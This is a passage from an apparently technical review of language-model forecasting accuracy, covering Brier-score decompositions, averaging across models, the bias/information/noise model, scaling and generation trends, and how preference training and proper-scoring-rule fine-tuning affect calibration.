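| The same, without a penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |

The two methods that removed all the inconsistency in the totals were less accurate than simple averaging. The smaller trained model was the most accurate, but its lead over averaging was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Dropping the consistency penalty didn't make it less accurate, whereas hiding the original reasoning cut the improvement to 2.7%, so the useful information was in the reasoning and consistency by itself added little.

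### Averaging across models

Different models might make different recurring errors, which would partly cancel in an average. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested this with three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between models' errors, p − o, averaged 0.77 across pairs of models. It was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

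If k unbiased forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them multiplies the Brier score by

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

With three forecasters and a correlation of 0.77, the factor is 0.85. The three are equivalent to about 1.2 forecasters with independent errors, slightly fewer than Spiro's 1.3.

Averaging the three models' forecasts is still worthwhile. Spiro doesn't report a Brier score for the average, but the published scores, biases and correlations imply about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for the best single model and a mean of 0.175 for the three individual scores. Adding any number of similar models would lower the score only to about 0.137, while the Metaculus community scored 0.084. The models' probabilities were also too high by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging can't remove a bias they all share.

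The correlation of 0.77 overstates how much scatter the models share, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Two calibrated forecasters with slopes of 0.4 and a base rate of 50% would each have a Brier score of 0.15, with 0.09 from V(1 − s)² and 0.06 from scatter. Even if their scatter were uncorrelated, their errors would have a correlation of 0.09/0.15, or 0.6. Averaging their forecasts would halve the scatter and lower the score to 0.12. Spiro doesn't report the correlation between the models' probabilities within the Yes group and within the No group, which would be a better test of shared scatter.

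Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in human crowds. Since the outcome term affects people's errors too, a fair comparison would need both groups to answer the same questions.

Averaging can also make forecasts worse when one model is much better than the others. When the prompts in Fezzi's study left out the number of patients enrolled, the average of four models had an AUC of 0.860, while Claude Opus 5.5 alone had 0.899.

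Copies of the same model can also work together on a forecast. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) tested five ways of organising Claude Opus 4.6 agents on 100 Polymarket questions. No difference between arrangements remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though 100 questions are too few to rule out modest differences.

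### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) took a different approach to separating useful variation from errors. Turtel and colleagues later applied its model, known as BIN, to language models.

BIN assumes that a hidden, normally distributed quantity lies behind each event, and that the event happens if this quantity is above zero. The quantity has a variance of 1 and a mean of μ*, which sets the base rate. The forecaster sees a signal that is also normally distributed and may be partly related to the hidden quantity. Three parameters describe the forecaster:

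- Bias (μ) shifts the signal up or down. The software guide on CRAN, an archive of packages for the statistics language R, explains it as a mistaken base rate. If the true base rate is 50%, a bias of 0.1 makes the forecaster act as if it were 54%.
- Information (γ) is the share of the hidden quantity's variance that the signal captures, from 0 for none to 1 for all.
- Noise (δ) is extra variance in the signal that is unrelated to the event.

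The signal's variance is γ + δ, but the forecaster treats all of it as information. The stated probability is Φ(signal/√(1 − γ)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

The original data came from four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The organisers tried training people in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, and identifying the best forecasters. All three improved accuracy, and *Bias, Information, Noise* found that lower noise was a major reason. According to a summary in Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, training reduced noise slightly and teamwork reduced it a lot. Teamwork also improved information on short-range questions and reduced bias on long-range ones.

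A follow-up paper by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and extracted more information.

BIN's noise differs from scatter. A calibrated forecaster has no noise but usually has scatter. Noise is also broader than random variation between runs, because a forecaster who reacts to the same irrelevant evidence every time is noisy in BIN's sense. Unlike scatter, the estimate of noise depends on the assumption of normal distributions.

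Noise in the signal can also change the slope. The table shows a forecaster with a base rate of 50%, no bias and information of 0.5, first without noise and then with noise of 0.5. The last row shows the average of a very large number of answers, assuming the noise is different on every run.

| Forecaster | Slope | Scatter | Benchmark s(1 − s)V | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
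| Noise of 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.232 |
| Average of many noisy answers | 0.268 | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.170 |

The noise lowers the slope because probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. When an event is likely, an error that strengthens the signal can raise the probability only a little, but an opposite error can lower it a lot. Averaging the probabilities doesn't restore the slope, and it leaves the scatter below the benchmark, so the averaged forecasts are hedged. Moving them away from 50% would bring the score back to 0.167.

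Averaging should come before spreading, because spreading magnifies any random variation left in the forecasts. When Yuan and colleagues spread out GPT-5.1's single answers by multiplying their log-odds by √3, the Brier score got 1.7% worse.

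## Changes with model size and generation

A larger or newer model can get a better Brier score by separating Yes from No more sharply, by stating better-calibrated probabilities, or both. Most published comparisons that break down the score use Murphy's terms, but one of these, resolution, can be converted to Yates's slope. Resolution is the variance the forecasts would have after full recalibration, and the variance of calibrated forecasts is sV, so resolution divided by V gives the slope after recalibration, called the "recalibrated slope" below.

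### Claude and Qwen without news

Li and colleagues drew 3,000 resolved Yes/No questions in nine subject areas from Polymarket. About half had resolved by the end of 2024 and the rest after late June 2025. The models received only the question text.

The two Qwen2.5 models have about 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts for Claude, so the study compared newer versions with older ones and the Opus tier with the cheaper Sonnet tier. The table gives the differences on the newer questions. A negative number means the second model did better.

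| Comparison | Difference in Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B to Qwen 32B | −0.024 | −0.035 to −0.014 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | +0.004 | −0.004 to +0.011 |
| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 | +0.009 | +0.001 to +0.017 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.1 | −0.003 | −0.011 to +0.004 |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6 | +0.004 | −0.005 to +0.014 |

Only the larger Qwen model brought a significant improvement, and even that may have had little to do with information about the questions. Qwen 32B scored 0.024 better than Qwen 7B. Qwen 7B scored 0.018 worse than the base-rate forecast, so it could have made three quarters of that improvement by giving the base rate for every question. Qwen 32B beat the base-rate forecast by 0.006, which was not statistically significant.

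The decline from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 was significant but concentrated in a few subjects. On 34 geopolitics questions, the score worsened from 0.102 to 0.229. Geopolitics, politics and finance supplied only 112 of the roughly 1,500 questions but account for about 60% of the decline, when each subject's change is weighted by its number of questions. A few related events could have caused much of the decline.

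The study lists January 2026 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, so that data could include the answers to some of the newer questions that resolved in the second half of 2025. (The study also lists December 2025 as the model's release date, so at least one of these dates must be wrong.) Even so, Sonnet 4.6 had no measurable lead over Sonnet 4.5.

### Older and newer events

The study also gives Murphy's terms for Opus. It doesn't specify the version, but the score on newer events is close to Opus 4.6's 0.192 and well above Opus 4.1's 0.183. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

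| | Events up to the end of 2024 | Events from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |
| Margin over the base rate | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Recalibrated slope | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Opus's Brier score improved by 0.014, but the newer questions were also easier for a forecaster who always stated the base rate, whose score (V) improved by 0.018. Opus's performance relative to that forecaster therefore got slightly worse.

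Opus lost resolution and gained calibration on the newer events, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. One explanation is that the older events fall within its training period, so it may have recalled some outcomes correctly and others incorrectly, and given confident answers in both cases. On newer events it had less to recall and may have given less confident answers. However, the intervals for the two periods overlap for both resolution and calibration, so the changes may be smaller than they look.

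### Stronger models with the same news

Newer and larger models do better in studies that give them evidence. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether New Zealand would recognise Palestine. Other agents determined the answers in January 2026. The base rate was 29.2%, so V was 0.207.

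The researchers had one model collect evidence from the web. Each forecaster then read that evidence and stated a probability without searching further.

| Forecaster | Evidence collected by | Brier | Reliability | Resolution | Recalibrated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.32 |
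| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.26 |

In three comparisons, both models had the same evidence: GPT-5 Mini with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro. The stronger model's resolution was 0.009 higher in each. Calibration improved in both comparisons involving Gemini models, but GPT-5 was slightly worse calibrated than GPT-5 Mini. These models therefore improved mainly by distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and better searching cannot explain this because the evidence was the same.

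The difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro is larger, at 0.031, but the comparison involves both a new forecaster and evidence from a different model.

All five models overestimated the probability of Yes on average. Their mean forecasts were between 37% and 42%, 8 to 13 points above the base rate, so the squared bias was between 0.006 and 0.016. Removing even the smallest of these biases would have improved a model's score by as much as replacing GPT-5 Mini with GPT-5.

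FutureSearch, the forecasting company where Bosse and colleagues work, has since tested newer models on questions about past events. The agents all search the same frozen copy of the web, but each chooses what to read. On 1,417 questions in FutureSearch's second benchmark, Opus 4.6 was the best single agent, with a Brier score of 0.130 and a resolution of 0.075. Grok 4.20 Beta had the worst score of the four single agents (0.165) because its resolution was only 0.039. Its calibration error was already the lowest of the four, at 0.003, so better calibration could have improved its score by at most about 0.003.

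The third benchmark ran from June to August 2026 and had 2,015 Yes/No questions and 371 numeric ones. On the Yes/No questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.130 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.139. The two had the same effort setting and training data ending in the same month, which makes this a better test of model tier than most. Opus's lead on the full set was highly significant, but the full GLM-5.3 did no better than the lighter GLM-5.3-Flash.

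Claude Opus 5 scored 0.116, but its training data ended in May 2026, four months later than Opus 4.8's and close to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch looked for signs that the model had seen the answers and found none. When asked about five events from May 2026, such as the Eurovision winner, the model got all five wrong. The company acknowledges that more recent knowledge might still have helped the model search.

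### KalshiBench's confidence scores

KalshiBench seems to show that a strong model using a lot of reasoning can forecast very badly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) asked five models 300 questions from the US prediction market Kalshi, without giving them any news. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, and 40% resolved Yes, so always forecasting 40% would have given a Brier score of 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.433 on its highest reasoning setting. Nel concluded that extended reasoning made calibration worse.

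GPT-5.2 more likely misunderstood the prompt and gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. Each model was supposed to answer Yes or No and then state its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times but gave a number below 50% only once. If it did misunderstand, the benchmark would have treated "No, 90% sure" as a 90% chance of Yes.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Published Brier score | Slope of the Yes/No answers |
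|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 | 35 points |
| Kimi K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 | 26 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 | 23 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 | 22 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 | 21 points |

If every number GPT-5.2 gave was its confidence in its stated answer, its Brier score would be about 0.25, based on the published averages. That is still slightly worse than the base rate, but it is not a collapse in calibration. The other three low-scoring models seem to have mixed the two meanings, so their scores are hard to correct without the individual answers.

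The Yes/No answers don't have this problem. The last column gives the slope when each Yes counts as 100% and each No as 0%. Opus 4.5 still comes first, 14 points ahead of GPT-5.2. That lead is about twice the standard error it would have if the models had answered separate questions. KalshiBench therefore provides some evidence that Opus separated outcomes better, but little evidence about the effect of reasoning.

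### Does access to news explain the conflict?

Newer Claude models did no better than older ones on Polymarket questions when given no news, but newer models did do better in the FutureSearch studies, where they had evidence. Access to news could explain the difference if stronger models are mainly better at weighing evidence, because a model given only the question would have little to weigh.

Opus 4.6's results fit this idea. On Polymarket questions without news, it beat the base rate by 11% but did worse than its predecessor. On FutureSearch's second benchmark, where it could search, it beat the base rate by about 35% and scored best among the single agents. The two sets of questions differed, though, so news may not explain the whole improvement.

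*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested the effect of news directly by giving several models the same 150 questions from the first half of 2025, with and without up to ten news snippets per question. Its Brier scores need the same caution as KalshiBench's. GPT-4.1 scored 0.40 on geopolitics with 88% of its answers right, but the worst possible score at that accuracy is 0.34 if the model's numbers are probabilities of Yes that agree with its answers.

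The number of correct answers is safer to use:

| Model | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 88 |

Only GPT-5, the newest of the four, did better with news. Its average Brier score across the six subjects also fell, from 0.228 to 0.212. The other models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or recent headlines. One question about applications to MATS, an academic programme, came with snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model changed a correct Yes to No. The results support the idea that stronger models use evidence better, but changes of three to six answers out of 150 could easily be due to chance.

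News can't be the whole explanation, because models have also improved without it. Bastani and colleagues estimated in October 2025 that the scores of the best models without tools or market prices were improving by 0.036 a year on ForecastBench's market questions. Later training data may have contributed, since a model trained on last spring's news has an advantage over one whose training data ends two years earlier, even if neither can search.

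The Claude models in the Polymarket study were also released close together. By the study's dates, each newer version came out about three months after the older one, so ForecastBench's trend would predict an improvement of only 0.009. But the intervals for both the Sonnet and the Opus pair exclude even that. The remaining conflict may come from the questions or from these particular versions. Running Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 on one set of questions, with and without the same documents, would show how much news matters.

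### Memory of past events

Without news, a model has to rely on what it remembers. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested four models on 1,300 Polymarket questions that closed in 2023 and 2024. They prompted each model to use any memory of the event and to give a probability, any outcome it remembered, and supporting facts.

The paper's Murphy table has an error. It gives resolutions of 0.002 to 0.005, which would make every Brier score at least 0.21, but the reported scores are between 0.08 and 0.14. The resolutions below are the values needed to match the other figures.

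| Model | Brier | Reliability | Implied resolution | Recalibrated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.082 | 0.008 | 0.139 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.131 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.141 | 0.024 | 0.094 | 0.45 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first, but its place is uncertain because its figures cover 993 questions, while those for the other models cover 1,150. Opus beat Sonnet by 0.039, of which 0.025 came from resolution and 0.014 from calibration. The models could have known the answers, so these differences measure memory at least as much as judgment.

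Opus's resolution of 0.120 is also much higher than the 0.048 that Li and colleagues found for Opus on events up to the end of 2024. The model versions, questions and prompts all differed. A model given only a question and a request for a probability may not use all the information it retained from training.

To see whether poor memory goes with poor forecasts, the researchers found the ten most similar past questions about other events for each question. They graded a model's memory of each from 0 (the wrong outcome) to 1 (the right outcome with accurate supporting facts). Among past questions, squared error was 0.0065 lower when the average grade was 0.1 higher. This compares different models on the same question, so the result isn't just due to some questions being easier.

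False memories seem to increase forecast error more than missing memories do. If a model remembered the wrong outcome for one more of the ten similar questions, instead of the right outcome with some wrong details, its expected squared error was 0.020 higher. If it remembered nothing about that question, the error was only 0.007 higher. False memories may be one source of the recurring errors that averaging cannot remove.

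These results mostly concern events the models could have learned about in training. To test real forecasts, the study used questions closing between September 2026 and 2030. Their outcomes were unknown, so Bhaskara and colleagues measured the squared difference between each model's forecast and the market price. If the price were the true probability, this squared difference would equal the model's expected Brier score minus the market's. It averaged 0.066 for GPT-5.5, 0.072 for Opus, 0.079 for Gemini and 0.080 for Sonnet.

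Better recall of similar events was again associated with smaller distances from market prices, but the effect was less than half as large, with distance falling by 0.0028 for a 0.1 rise in the grade. The effect was not significant on a logarithmic measure. Gemini also recalled past events better than Opus but was further from market prices, so better recall does not guarantee better forecasts.

### Release dates, tools and reasoning effort

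Trends by release date often reflect both better models and better ways of using them. On ForecastBench, difficulty-adjusted Brier scores improved overall by 0.016 a year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101. But GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market prices in its prompts. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, estimates that the information models add to those prices stayed near zero in 25 ForecastBench rounds between 2024 and 2026.

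Differences in tools and method complicate the more recent comparison. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 0.117 with the 0.102 that a preview of Grok 4.20 achieved a year later. Claude had a basic prompt and no news, while Grok could search the web and posts on X, and xAI averaged eight of its forecasts. The run-to-run variation that Yuan and colleagues found in GPT-5.1 implies that averaging eight answers would improve the score by about 0.010. If Grok's answers varied as much, averaging alone could account for about two thirds of the improvement from Claude to Grok.

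Market prices can have a similar effect. The forecasting company Cassi had a model reconsider forecasts that differed a lot from the market, which improved its system's score by nearly 0.01. The Forecasting Research Institute announced parity with superforecasters in July 2026, but that result also came from complete forecasting systems, so it cannot show how much the underlying models had improved.

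More reasoning effort does not reliably help. In an undated ranking on Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the high-effort versions of GPT-5.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked above the default versions, but high-effort GPT-5 ranked just below default GPT-5. In FutureSearch's results on web research tasks, where higher scores are better, going from low to high effort raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.514 to 0.553 but lowered GPT-5's from 0.496 to 0.481.

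Different effort settings can also hide differences between generations. In FutureSearch's third forecasting benchmark, GPT-6 Astra ran at low effort and the older GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium. Their scores were not significantly different, and it is unclear whether Astra would have scored better than Sol at the same setting.

None of these effort comparisons reports the components of the Brier score, but Bosse and colleagues report them for an experiment with extra research. On 500 of their questions, they had GPT-5 research and forecast three to five smaller questions related to each main one, then gave the results to Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Reliability improved from 0.026 to 0.008, while resolution fell from 0.091 to 0.083. The gain therefore came from better calibration, whereas a stronger model reading the same evidence had mainly improved resolution.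 The Brier score improved in 94% of bootstrap samples. Some of the gain may have come from later news, because the extra research took place two days after the original research.

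## Changes with fine-tuning

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further for a narrower goal, such as writing answers that people like or forecasting events. Fine-tuning can change a model's probabilities a lot even when it adds little knowledge.

### Preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

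OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before RLHF and much less so afterwards. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found the same problem across different models.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to its top answer on each of a group of questions, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. The training loss is a logarithmic score, so moving some probability away from the top answers would lower it. Long training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict before answering how likely it is to give each answer. Preference training doesn't use a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't push the model to correct the same error.

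Their experiments support this. They sampled 50 answers to each question and treated the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version fine-tuned on example answers, which is training that still uses the logarithmic score, was also fairly well calibrated, but the version that then went through DPO was not. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also reports good calibration after training on examples and worse calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO.

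### Where the damage lies

These studies mostly report calibration error, which doesn't distinguish between bias, stretched forecasts and lost slope. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) gives enough figures for a more detailed diagnosis. It compares six base models with their fine-tuned chat versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy rose by almost 5 percentage points on average, but every model's Brier score got worse. About four fifths of the rise in calibration error came from the fine-tuning and the rest from the chat format.

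The paper describes scoring all four options on each question, but the published scores are consistent only with scoring the chosen answer. Gemma 3 4B could not have scored 0.416 at 58% accuracy if all four options were scored, because their probabilities can't total more than 100%. When only the chosen answer is scored, the base rate is the model's accuracy, so the table shows how far each model beat a forecaster who always stated that accuracy. The bias can't be larger than the calibration error, so the last column removes the largest bias the figures allow.

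| Model | Brier, base | Brier, chat | Margin, base | Margin, chat | Margin, chat, without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.171 | 0.201 | 27% | 6% | at most 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.123 | 0.143 | 36% | 13% | at most 20% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.171 | 0.246 | 22% | −24% | at most 5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.114 | 0.143 | 25% | −2% | at most 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.197 | 0.416 | 21% | −71% | at most 2% |
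| Gemma 3 27B | 0.142 | 0.245 | 28% | −29% | at most 3% |

Bias therefore accounts for much of the damage, but even without it, every chat model would have a smaller margin than its base model. Gemma 3 4B scored almost exactly what it would have scored by claiming 100% confidence in every answer, which leaves almost no slope between right and wrong answers.

Recalibration may be able to restore the lost slope. If a model gives 99.9% to most of its right answers and 98% to most of its wrong ones, the slope is tiny, but the right answers still mostly rank higher, so recalibration could spread the numbers out again. AUC would show whether this ranking survived fine-tuning, which accuracy, calibration error and the Brier score cannot show.

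The same overconfidence can also appear in different components of the Brier score, depending on what researchers score. Suppose a model is always certain and is right 70% of the time. If researchers score its confidence in its own answers, the bias is 0.3 and the scatter is zero. If they instead score the same answers as probabilities of Yes, on questions where half resolve Yes and the model errs equally often in both directions, the bias is zero and the scatter is 0.21. The Brier score is 0.30 either way. Preference training that makes a model more certain will therefore appear as bias in a study of self-assessment and as excess scatter in a study of forecasting.

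Fine-tuning may also add real scatter. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the RLHF-trained Llama 2 Chat was more sensitive to paraphrasing than its base model.

### Shifts in the average probability

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) measured whether fine-tuning moves a model's probabilities up or down. They wrote 60 scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. Their measure, Skew, is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100 points. They compared eleven base models with their chat versions.

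Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. Fine-tuning therefore has no single effect on the average probability. The size of the effect is less certain for the two largest Llama pairs, because those base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time.

Skew measures a tendency to overstate the probability of whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimism, but a model that gives 60% to both success and failure has a Skew of +20 without rating success as more likely. A model that gives 90% to every success and 10% to every failure has a Skew of zero, even though it strongly favours success.

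That tendency is closely related to Yates's bias. The scenarios have no real outcomes, but each would have to end in either success or failure, so the base rate across both versions of the questions must be 50% and the bias is half the Skew. For Llama 3.1 70B, the bias went from about −2 points to +6, which would add roughly 0.004 to the Brier score on such a set. For Qwen3 14B, it went from +8 points to almost zero, which would remove about 0.006. These effects are small compared with the damage to confidence on MMLU. Determining whether a model is too hopeful about the successes alone would require real outcomes.

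### Training on resolved questions

If preference training harms calibration because it doesn't reward honest probabilities, one remedy is to reward them. Turtel and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-120B, using questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026. They trained the model on 7,076 questions and tested it on another 965, of which 28.5% resolved Yes. For each question, the model read summaries of articles published before the forecast date.

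They trained five copies, each with a different strictly proper scoring rule as the reward: the Brier score, the logarithmic score, the spherical score and two rules from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 50%.

During training, the model answers each question eight times, and each answer receives a reward based on the probability it gives and the actual outcome. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

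Suppose an event has a true probability of 20% and the model gives only the answers 10%, 20% and 30%. The table shows each answer's advantage under the Brier reward for each outcome, and its average advantage under the Brier and logarithmic rewards.

| Answer | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Brier, average | Log, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.163 | +0.037 | −0.003 | −0.021 |
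| 20% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.023 |
| 30% | +0.157 | −0.043 | −0.003 | −0.002 |

The honest answer has the best average score under both rules, because both are proper. The Brier reward treats 10% and 30% as equally bad, while the logarithmic reward penalises 10% about nine times as heavily as 30%. Training on the logarithmic score therefore gives a model a stronger incentive to avoid probabilities that are too low.

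With unlimited data and training, this difference wouldn't matter, because every rule leads to the same honest answer. In practice, each question has only one outcome, and that outcome can give the wrong answer a better score than the honest one, by a margin much larger than the honest answer's average advantage. Turtel and colleagues stopped training after 200 steps, so what a model had learned by then could depend on which errors its reward penalised most.

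In the extreme case of Beta(8,8), the incentive to correct an error in a forecast of 10% is more than a thousand times weaker than for an equal error at 50%. Training on it therefore gives a model almost no incentive to distinguish 2% from 10%.

The standard version of the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can remove the incentive to be honest because it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In the example above, the rewards vary more when the event happens, so the division shrinks the advantages more in that case. The 10% answer then has the highest average advantage, and the model learns to understate the chance of unlikely events. Turtel and colleagues left out the division for this reason.

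*AlphaBet* (2026), which also trains forecasters on the Brier score, points out that the logarithmic score is no longer exactly proper when a floor keeps probabilities above zero.

### What the training improved

Fine-tuning improved the model under all five rewards. With V at 0.204, the untrained model beat the base-rate forecast by about 9%, and the two best fine-tuned models beat it by about 19%.

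| Reward | Brier | Margin over base rate | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 9% | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 19% | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 19% | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 18% | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 18% | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 15% | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |

The Brier-trained model improved by 0.0213 (95% interval 0.0118 to 0.0314), so training clearly helped. The difference of 0.0005 between the Brier-trained and log-trained models is far too small to show which is better.

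Turtel and colleagues then estimated where the improvements came from using the bias, information and noise (BIN) model, which treats a forecast as a signal that is partly related to the event and partly random. The figures below are percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. A negative figure means the component made the score worse.

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
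|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

(The observed improvements for the first two models were slightly larger, at about 11%.)

Lower bias accounted for more than half of the improvement in every model. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so the untrained model was probably overestimating the chance of Yes. Training could correct much of this bias just by teaching the model that only 27% of the training questions had resolved Yes.

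The two best models differ in how the rest of their estimated gain splits between information and noise. Information accounts for 37% of the Brier-trained model's gain but only 13% of the log-trained model's, which came more from lower noise. Turtel and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward may affect the structure of a model's errors as well as their size.

### Does the Brier reward teach more information?

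Turtel and colleagues checked this conclusion by training three copies of the model with each of the two rewards, using different random seeds. The Brier-trained copies no longer outperformed the others.

| Average of three copies | Brier | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | 0.1662 | 0.0655 | 0.7395 |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.1651 | 0.0426 | 0.7395 |

The copies trained on the Brier score had slightly worse Brier scores than the other copies, and the two groups had the same average AUC. Yet BIN estimated a probability above 99.9% that the Brier-trained copies had more information. It also estimated that they had more noise and more bias.

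Equal AUC is consistent with this. In the BIN model, AUC depends on how closely the signal is correlated with the event. The square of that correlation is γ²/(γ + δ), where γ is information and δ is noise. A forecaster with more information and just enough extra noise to offset it ranks events as well as one with less of both.

BIN can also count overconfidence as information, which is the harder problem. Suppose a calibrated forecaster has a base rate of 50%, information of 0.25 and no noise. If every forecast is stretched away from 50% by the same proportion on BIN's normal scale, 70% becomes 74%. The forecaster has learned nothing and the order of the forecasts is unchanged, but BIN's equations now give information of 0.30 and noise of 0.06. Information rises because BIN assumes that forecasters who state more extreme probabilities believe they know more, so it attributes part of the stretch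 to information.

The Beta(8,8) model suggests this could be happening. The BIN estimate of its added information is as high as the Brier-trained model's, but its AUC is below the log-trained model's and its calibration is the worst of the five. Its reward also does little to discourage extreme probabilities. The Brier-trained copies show a milder version of this pattern, with the same AUC as the log-trained copies but worse calibration.

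There is also evidence that the Brier-trained model had real extra information. In the main experiment, taking the median of five answers raised its AUC from 0.751 to 0.771 and the log-trained model's from 0.741 to 0.752. One would expect the larger rise for the Brier-trained model if noise had been hiding this information, and stretching alone wouldn't produce it. The BIN analysis of the three copies also used averages of five answers, whereas the AUCs of 0.7395 appear to describe single answers, so the averaged forecasts may have had AUCs that differed from one another.

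But the main experiment had only one copy per reward, and AUC varied by almost 0.02 among the three copies later trained with the Brier reward. The Brier-trained model in the main experiment also wrote more than twice as much per answer as the log-trained one, so any extra information could have come from longer reasoning.

A better test would average many answers from each copy, recalibrate the averages on one set of questions, and compare AUC, slope and Brier score on another. If the Brier-trained copies' forecasts contain more information about outcomes, their recalibrated averages should score better. If the BIN result instead reflects stretched forecasts, the advantage should disappear. The test would need more than three copies per reward, because copies trained on the same data can differ noticeably in performance by chance.

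### Training models to report their own confidence

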